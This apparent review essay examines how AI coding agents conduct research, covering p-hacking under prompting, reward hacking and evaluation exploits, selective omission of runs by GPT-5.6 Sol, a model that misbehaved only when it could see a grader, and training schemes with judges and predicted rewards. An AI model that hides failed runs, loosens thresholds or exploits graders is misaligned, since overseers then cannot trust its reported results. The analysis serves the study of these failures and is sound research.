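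*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested how two coding agents analyse a social-science hypothesis when told to p-hack. In 20 runs per agent, the prompt told them to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best matched the hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both increases could be due to chance.

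However, the first agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. It wrote less explicit plans, which left it more room to decide afterwards what counted as support. In one run it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10, when the usual limit is 0.05. The bias entered when the agent interpreted its numbers, so someone who checked only the calculations would have missed it. But the agent was following its instructions, so this is better evidence about prompts than about habits from training.

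Agents sometimes avoid p-hacking on their own. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) warns that this caution gives no statistical guarantee. It proposes replaying an agent's work to measure how selectively the agent reports results, and then correcting the p-value. An agent's selective reporting may be easier to correct than a human researcher's, because a human can't analyse the same data again with no memory of the first attempt.

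### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their shadow evaluations, and the logs contain two good examples of honest work. On the Personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the agent's headline claim. On the TabPFN project, a replication seemed to reverse the agent's disappointing result, but the agent rechecked the statistics, found an error and kept the original result.

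Kirgis and colleagues defined reward hacking narrowly, as hiding or misrepresenting work to support a more compelling conclusion. Some of their collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, suspected that its results came from "post hoc choices", made after seeing the data.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval. In the shadow evaluation, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In InnovationEval, it repeated near-identical runs and left them out of the write-up. If Sol had a fixed habit of making work look successful, it should have shown that habit in both. InnovationEval gave it a score to raise and a baseline to beat, whereas a negative paper was acceptable in the shadow evaluation. Sol's behavior resembles that of the model Qi and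 colleagues trained, which misbehaved only where it could see a grader. The comparison is loose, though, because Sol also knew that reviewers would grade its shadow paper, and there was only one such project.

Agents don't always cheat when they are scored. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every TasteVal run, and it flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Training on the validation set was the most common violation, accounting for a third of the invalid submissions across all models.

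TasteVal's separate Coder and its monitors leave a model few opportunities to cheat. The auditor was itself built on Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed its accusations by hand, but this can't reveal cheating that the auditor missed. The audit covered how models got their scores, not how they described their work, so GPT-6 Astra could pass it and still fail to credit SDPO in InnovationEval.

Outright exploits were uncommon in another set of scored research tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions and found that 16 (6.3%) exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. GPT-5.5 produced eight of these. Each solution was the highest-scoring of three attempts, and exploits raise scores, so the rate across all attempts may be lower.

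### A society of 936 agents

The largest study of agents' research habits ran for twelve weeks in 2026. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories write papers, share code and review one another's work. Maier (2026) describes the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People chose the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models.

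In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of making them. Only 22.6% of all studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. If the agents had learned to present everything as a success, that share should have been much higher. However, the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so agents had little reason to hide them.

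The agents also founded a journal. When a shortage of credit stopped the usual reviews, its AI editor read the code of three papers awaiting review and found a serious problem in each, such as a program that looked up the answer key. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

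This is encouraging, but the agent acted only after a warning. Reviewers who read only the text helped much less. They objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had openly described the limitation. When an editor turned 276 reviewer criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data, about half of the major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion.

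The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Some agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous, but the AI judges' ratings of its rigour are weak evidence either way. The judges rated a sample of the papers about two points higher than comparable human preprints on a 10-point scale. According to Maier, though, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ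 significantly from the human ones. The judges also read only the text, and the study found that AI judges working that way often failed a basic test with scrambled words.

### Giving up on ideas that might work

An honest agent can still reach a false conclusion by stopping too soon. Suppose an idea works, but a small experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. An agent that runs one such experiment and drops the idea if it finds no effect will wrongly drop it 70% of the time.

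Hasty rejection of hypotheses may have shaped the papers in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues observed that the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker idea. A rule against writing the paper in the first 48 hours was meant to prevent this, but it allowed an exception if a subagent declared that there had been enough exploration.

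Fable 5.1's attempt at InnovationEval is an even clearer case, because the model abandoned SDPO, which is known to work, after several negative experiments. Its version may have had a bug, or the experiments may have been too small, but in either case the model should have kept checking.

Giving up early can also look like finishing a task superficially, because a paper that reports a negative result lets the agent stop, even if it isn't impressive. Coding practice might encourage this by teaching a model to submit as soon as its work seems acceptable. But in InnovationEval, the same kind of model kept running experiments long after its method had failed, so a simple preference for less work can't explain both behaviors.

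### Where the habits might come from

None of these studies changes a model's training and then measures how it does research, so the cause of the corner-cutting is still open.

Human examples could explain much of the corner-cutting. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers but reproduced the findings of just 26%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that an automated check of psychology papers found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them. Published papers also rarely describe discarded runs, so a model that imitates them may leave out its own failed runs even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

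Agents' behavior also depends on the immediate task. Changing the prompt altered one agent's verdict on a social-science hypothesis, and Sol behaved much better when it had no baseline to beat. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work on SciIntegrity-Bench, which deliberately puts agents in situations where honesty conflicts with finishing the task. Such results may reflect pressure that agents rarely face elsewhere.

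All three systems in ResearchArena are commercial coding agents, yet the share of papers that didn't match their files ranged from 5% to 77%. That range is some evidence against a simple link between heavy coding practice and misreported experiments. Coding practice could still raise the risk of misreporting, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much.

Coding practice may explain poor statistics better than it explains dishonesty. A software test normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, so a model can practise on thousands of coding tasks without ever needing to repeat a measurement. It might learn to be careful about bugs but still trust the result of one lucky training run. That mistake would come from inexperience, whereas the models in InnovationEval understood the noise well enough to exploit it.

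In a 2026 experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's motives. They took copies of a model after different amounts of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and trained them on invented documents about what the grader wanted and what another authority, such as the user, wanted. If more reinforcement learning makes a model side with the grader, the model may be learning to seek reward for its own sake.

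vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after this stage of training. The effect didn't appear. Training on verifiable rewards therefore doesn't seem to make every model a reward seeker, though Olmo 3 is a single case and the test didn't involve any research.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. To apply this method to the hiding of unsuccessful runs, researchers would need to give a model experiments during its coding training and record how often it left those runs out of its reports.

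## Training on research tasks and grading the method

Developers can also train models on research itself. If a little research training makes a model that already codes well much better at research, then coding practice probably didn't teach it everything it needed. But the model may have improved because it copied a stronger model, got used to the task format, or simply had more training. Even training on office work improved one model's software engineering. The most informative experiments give the same coding help to versions with and without research training, so that better coding explains less of the difference.

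### Learning to direct a coding agent

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday under those conditions. Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small downloadable model that its maker promotes for "flagship-level coding". Faraday can hand programming work to Codex running the far larger GPT-5.5.

Falck and colleagues took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science, and blanked out one results figure at a time. An AI agent gets the rest of the paper and has one hour and a seventh of a high-end chip to reproduce the missing figure. The original experiment often needed far more computing power, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers on AI for science.

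A program can't easily check whether a smaller experiment is fair, so Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric, a list of grading criteria, for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then acted as the judge. It had ten minutes to inspect the agent's figure, code and record of work, and it could rerun the code. It scored five things from 0 to 1: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the paper's method, use of the computing budget, and integrity. The reward was the average of the five scores.

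Before training, Qwen did worse than every other agent in the comparison, including Codex alone, even though it could call on Codex. So part of what it learned in training must have been how to use Codex properly. But after training, Faraday did better than Codex alone, which it couldn't have done just by passing the work on. On the test tasks, its average score was 8% above Codex's and 6% above Claude Opus 4.8's. It beat both on 60% of the tasks, compared with the roughly one third expected if all three agents were equally good. Twenty-four rounds of automatic changes to Codex's prompt hardly narrowed the gap.

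Some of the differences look like experimental judgement. In one replication, Faraday ran the experiment five times at each training-set size and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt used one seed for each size. In another, a network failed to learn, and Codex, working for Faraday, tried to construct the network by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. When Codex worked alone, it picked a saved copy of the network that happened to show the desired result. These examples come from the tasks Faraday won by the widest margins, so they aren't typical. Across the training tasks, Faraday's experiments had more depth and supported the papers' claims better than Claude's, but the two scored about the same on integrity and faithfulness to the method.

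Faraday was also trained to score well with this judge, which gives it an advantage over Claude and Codex. Human experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues used only tasks on which the judge had already rated Faraday far ahead. The experts therefore confirmed many of the large gaps the judge found, but we don't know whether they would prefer Faraday on average.

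Coding skill still mattered even with research training. Falck and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same tasks without Codex. It did worse after the same number of training steps, despite having twice as long for each task, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps. A partly trained Faraday that had practised only with a weaker coding model improved when given GPT-5.5 as its assistant. The skills it had learned seem to add to good coding, as we would expect if coding practice had left some research skills undeveloped.

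### Synthetic projects and scientific software

Other research training is harder to separate from coding. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 invent small machine-learning projects. Of 1,000 topics, 555 became working tasks, each with a baseline program, a scoring script and, where needed, a real dataset. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, and the researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 to imitate about 17,000 of these attempts. The filter that worked best kept only attempts that beat the baseline, which a run could do by luck rather than careful work.

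The trained models' average scores on MLGym, a benchmark of similar projects, rose by 5.7% to 9.1%. On MLAgentBench, a similar benchmark, the largest model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.19 across three repeats. Results can vary widely between repeats. In a related experiment with a weaker teacher, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.58 with one seed and 0.63 with another. The trained version's average was 3% higher, but it scored lower than the original on one of the three seeds.

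The original models mostly failed by repeating the same kind of useless edit. The trained models got out of these loops and most often failed by submitting their work in the wrong format. That is a real improvement, but mainly in implementation. Training on ordinary bug fixing might have produced it too, but Cai and colleagues didn't train a copy that way to check.

The ScienceIDE project by Geng and colleagues is closer still to coding. In most of its tasks, a model has to repair scientific software, but the grader runs the simulation and checks its physical behavior, such as whether it conserves the quantities it should. They used these checks as rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 30 training steps, its average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.86 for a plasma simulator and from 0.29 to 0.57 for an ocean model. However, the test sets contained only 14 and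 21 tasks, and the instructions specified which file and line to fix. The model needed scientific knowledge to work out what the code should compute, but it didn't have to choose an experiment.

In one of Geng and colleagues' training runs, attempts that reached the limit on turns or text counted as failures, and these were often attempts at the hardest repairs. The model responded by writing less in each turn, going from about 1,100 tokens to 330. Its average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57, then fell to 0.08 because the shorter turns got less done and more attempts hit the limit. Geng and colleagues fixed this by no longer penalising the model's choices in attempts that hit the limit. In this case, limiting length trained the model to work less thoroughly, as a simple cost-benefit calculation would predict.

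Geng and colleagues also tested whether training on scientific software affects ordinary coding, with mixed results. They fine-tuned three Qwen models to imitate successful repairs by GPT-5.6 Sol, screened the models on 33 benchmark configurations, and checked some of the findings on new questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising defective code rose from 45.9% to 52.9%. The 9-billion-parameter model fixed 28 of 36 short Python programs, down from 31, a drop that could easily be due to chance. An apparent gain in C++ repair disappeared on the new questions.

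The largest confirmed gain was in sorting words alphabetically, from 27% to 63%, a task that has little to do with science or software. Picking the best results from so many comparisons also exaggerates the gains. Liu and colleagues trained a model to replicate papers, and the reinforcement-learning stage barely changed its SWE-bench Verified score. Research training doesn't seem to harm coding much, but nobody has shown that it reliably helps.

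### Predicting results before the run

Coding practice may also not teach models to predict the results of experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five leading models predicted how much various ideas would change the outcome of a training run. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variance in the results, and all five models underestimated the size of the changes. The choice of coding scaffold used to implement the ideas made little difference, so choosing good ideas probably mattered more than implementing them well.

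Models predict the results of experiments much better when they can read the results of earlier ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings and measured how well a model's ranking of proposed changes matched the real ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five settings without records, and 0.77 with records from the same setting in its prompt.

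Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in one setting, and the weakest model with records outscored the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at low effort raised the score to 0.89. So the models seem to have lacked knowledge of how such experiments turn out more than the ability to reason about them. Practice at fixing bugs supplies little of that knowledge, because it seldom involves training a network to see whether a change helps. But some of the missing knowledge is specific to the setting, and a good human researcher would also need to see a few results before predicting well in an unfamiliar one.

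In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program will print on the screen, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. The training data was about 497,000 programs and the output of each. On new programs, the model's predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that the researchers only prompted.

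However, the training and test programs came from the same 17 competitions. The model predicted 78.1% of validation scores to within 5%, but always guessing a competition's usual result would have got 55.2% of them right. Predicting that a program will crash is also closer to debugging than to experimental judgement. Still, an agent that used the predictions to choose which programs to run placed up to 22.1% higher on average in these competitions.

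### Training a model to propose better experiments

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used predictions to train a model's choices. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a recipe for training a language model, along with any earlier results, and proposes a change. A separate model, called the builder, writes the code. The quality of the proposal is

gain = error with the original recipe − error with the changed recipe

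Testing a proposal can take 45 GPU hours, and Lin and colleagues calculate that a typical course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such runs, costing more than $16 million. Instead of running every proposal, they gave another language model real experimental records, had it predict each proposal's gain, and based the reward on that prediction.

With a reward like this, the trained model can learn to raise its score by finding proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped at intervals to run some of the highest-rated proposals for real and add the results to the predictor's records. When they left the records unchanged, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. They also gave repeated proposals a lower reward than any new proposal that the builder could implement, because a repeat teaches the researcher nothing even if its predicted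 gain is high.

They then tested the trained model by actually running its proposals on tasks it hadn't seen. These are the results for ordinary language models, with the gain in thousandths of a bit per byte, a standard measure of prediction error:

| Who proposed the change | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen | −7.9 | 70% |
| Original Qwen with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
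| Qwen trained to imitate successful proposals | −23.0 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen trained on predicted gains | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained model also had the highest average gain on diffusion language models, which generate text in a different way.

This is probably the clearest evidence that ordinary training leaves out part of experimental judgement. The original Qwen very likely had a lot of coding practice, and it didn't need to write the code here, but most of its proposals made things worse. Training on the likely results of experiments fixed much of that. But just showing it 300 records also helped a lot, so some of what it lacked was knowledge of these particular set-ups rather than general research skill.

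The comparison with GPT-6 Sol is closer than the averages suggest. When GPT-6 Sol had the records, the trained model won only 51.7% of direct comparisons on ordinary language models, so its higher average must come from a minority of cases with large differences. The task is also narrow. The model proposes changes that should lower a known error, but doesn't have to decide what to measure or explain why a change worked.

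### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Lin and colleagues base their reward on the predicted result of an experiment. A reward for method depends on how the model did the work, so a careful attempt can score higher than a lucky one with the same result. Faraday's rubric partly rewards method, because it covers the design of the experiment and the agent's honesty as well as the final figure.

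Its weakness is that the judge often disagrees with experts. Falck and colleagues had experts rank several attempts at the same task and compared their rankings with the judge's. The judge and the experts agreed on the better of two attempts about 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.19 on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Two experts agreed about 65% of the time, and two runs of the judge about 83%. The judge and a simpler version of it disagreed on these tasks, so the judge may agree with experts more often on ordinary ones.

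These numbers show that the judge is consistent, but not that it is right. Consistency reduces noise in the training reward, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake. If the judge tends to prefer neat figures or confident explanations, training will favour those, whether or not the experiment was sound. In earlier tests, reviewers who saw only the finished paper missed many problems that were visible in the code and logs. Faraday's judge could see the code, which should make it harder to mislead, but one of its five scores was for how much the figure looked like the original.

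Falck and colleagues hid the rubrics from Faraday to discourage gaming. They also suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards gives a model a "moving target", unlike a test written in advance. That may help, but a model that trains against the same judge for hundreds of steps can learn what that judge scores highly without seeing a rubric.

### Judging each step

A single reward at the end of an attempt doesn't distinguish the model's good decisions from its bad ones. Falck and colleagues also had their judge divide the credit among the agent's turns. Suppose an attempt earns an advantage of 0.5 and has ten turns of equal length. Training would normally apply 0.5 to every turn. If the judge gives half of the credit to the turn in which the agent designed a good control, that turn gets 2.5 and each of the others gets about 0.28.

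When Falck and colleagues removed this feature late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps. The feature made training more stable, but they didn't test whether it also made the agent more careful. The scheme also can't penalize a careless step in a successful attempt. It can only give the step very little credit, because the judge just divides up the credit that the attempt has earned.

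Another approach is to compare each of an AI's decisions with what a human researcher did. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, reconstructed human decisions from the saved code changes behind 599 NeurIPS conference papers. A language model grouped the changes into 13,271 decisions, such as trying a new method or adding an ablation. The original researchers later replaced or abandoned nearly a quarter of these decisions.

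Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict a human's next decision in a project from the earlier ones, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. An AI judge scored each prediction out of 4, with up to two points for choosing the same part of the project as the human and up to two for doing the same kind of thing to it. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 1.20 to 1.51.

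They also tested whether a project's history contains useful information that the finished paper lacks. They had Claude Opus 5 write general advice based on either the histories or the papers, then gave the advice to a different model. Advice from the histories raised that model's average score by 0.29 compared with no advice, while advice from the papers hardly helped. If models leave out failed experiments partly because papers do, histories like these could be better training material than papers.

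But the reward measures how closely a model matches a human decision, not whether the decision was good. A model gets full credit for matching a choice the researchers later abandoned, and little credit for proposing a better one. Code histories also don't record the reasoning behind a change or the experiments that researchers considered but didn't run.

### Running the experiment again

A grader could also ignore the model's reported result and rerun both the new method and the baseline with fresh seeds. A model would then gain nothing by running a useless method ten times and reporting the best run. None of these five training projects bases its reward on such reruns, although Faraday's judge was allowed to rerun code.

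Luck still affects fresh runs. In the learning-rate example, runs of the old schedule had a standard deviation of 0.02. If the grader ran each schedule three times, a new schedule with no real benefit would still look at least 0.02 better about 11% of the time. These errors would slow training, but they wouldn't teach the model to report results selectively, because that can improve its score only when the grader relies on self-reported results.

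Rerunning an experiment can't catch mistakes that recur in every run. A poorly tuned baseline, for example, will lose with every seed. Geng and colleagues found similar problems in scientific code. On one task, a wrong repair and a correct one both passed checks that compared repeated runs of the same program. On another, all three attempts by a leading model made the same wrong edit. Rerunning also takes a lot of compute. At 45 GPU hours each, three runs of a method and three of its baseline would take 270 GPU hours to produce a single reward.

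### Credit for correct predictions

A model could also earn credit for stating, before a run, what it expects to happen. This would make it harder for the model to decide afterwards what counts as success, as one agent did when it loosened its threshold to accept a weak result. A simple version of the reward is

reward = −(predicted result − measured result)²

This rule gives the model the highest average reward when it reports the result it expects. But if the model also chooses the experiments, it can get a high reward by running ones with obvious outcomes, such as a repeat of the last run. The developer could give credit only for beating a simple forecast, for example that the next result will equal the last one. Then the model could set the learning rate far too high and correctly predict that the run will fail. The simple forecast would be far off, so the model would get a lot of credit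 for an experiment that taught it nothing. It would be safer for someone else to choose the experiments, or to give credit for accurate predictions only when the experiment is worth running, which would again require a judge.

Training on predictions can go wrong even when the model doesn't choose the experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas will work better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently hacked the reward and produced incomplete reasoning, so the researchers had to train it on examples of complete reasoning first.

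### Reviewers that reject everything

Developers might also use AI reviewers as a source of reward. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer raised some of the human experts' main objections. Like the experts, it called the personality traits in the Personas paper "hand-picked" and objected that the TabPFN agent's few failed attempts couldn't show that no method would work. Yet the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing these flaws.

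Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models are better at judging research than at doing it. That is plausible, because it is easier to notice that a set of traits looks arbitrary than to find a principled way to choose them and run new experiments. If the reviews are accurate, developers could use them in reinforcement learning to improve the agents' research.

But two rejected papers can't show that the reviewers are accurate, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both. The matching objections are somewhat better evidence, although a long enough list of complaints will usually include some of the real problems. The balanced test by Luo and colleagues is more informative because it included both sound and flawed projects. Audits with access to records of the work did well on it.

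A reviewer that gave every paper the same low score would also be useless for training. If the scores varied, the model might learn to raise them by adding caveats, which takes less work than running a better experiment. A developer could give credit for a revision only if the model had run a new experiment in response to the criticism, but the model might then learn to run a token one.
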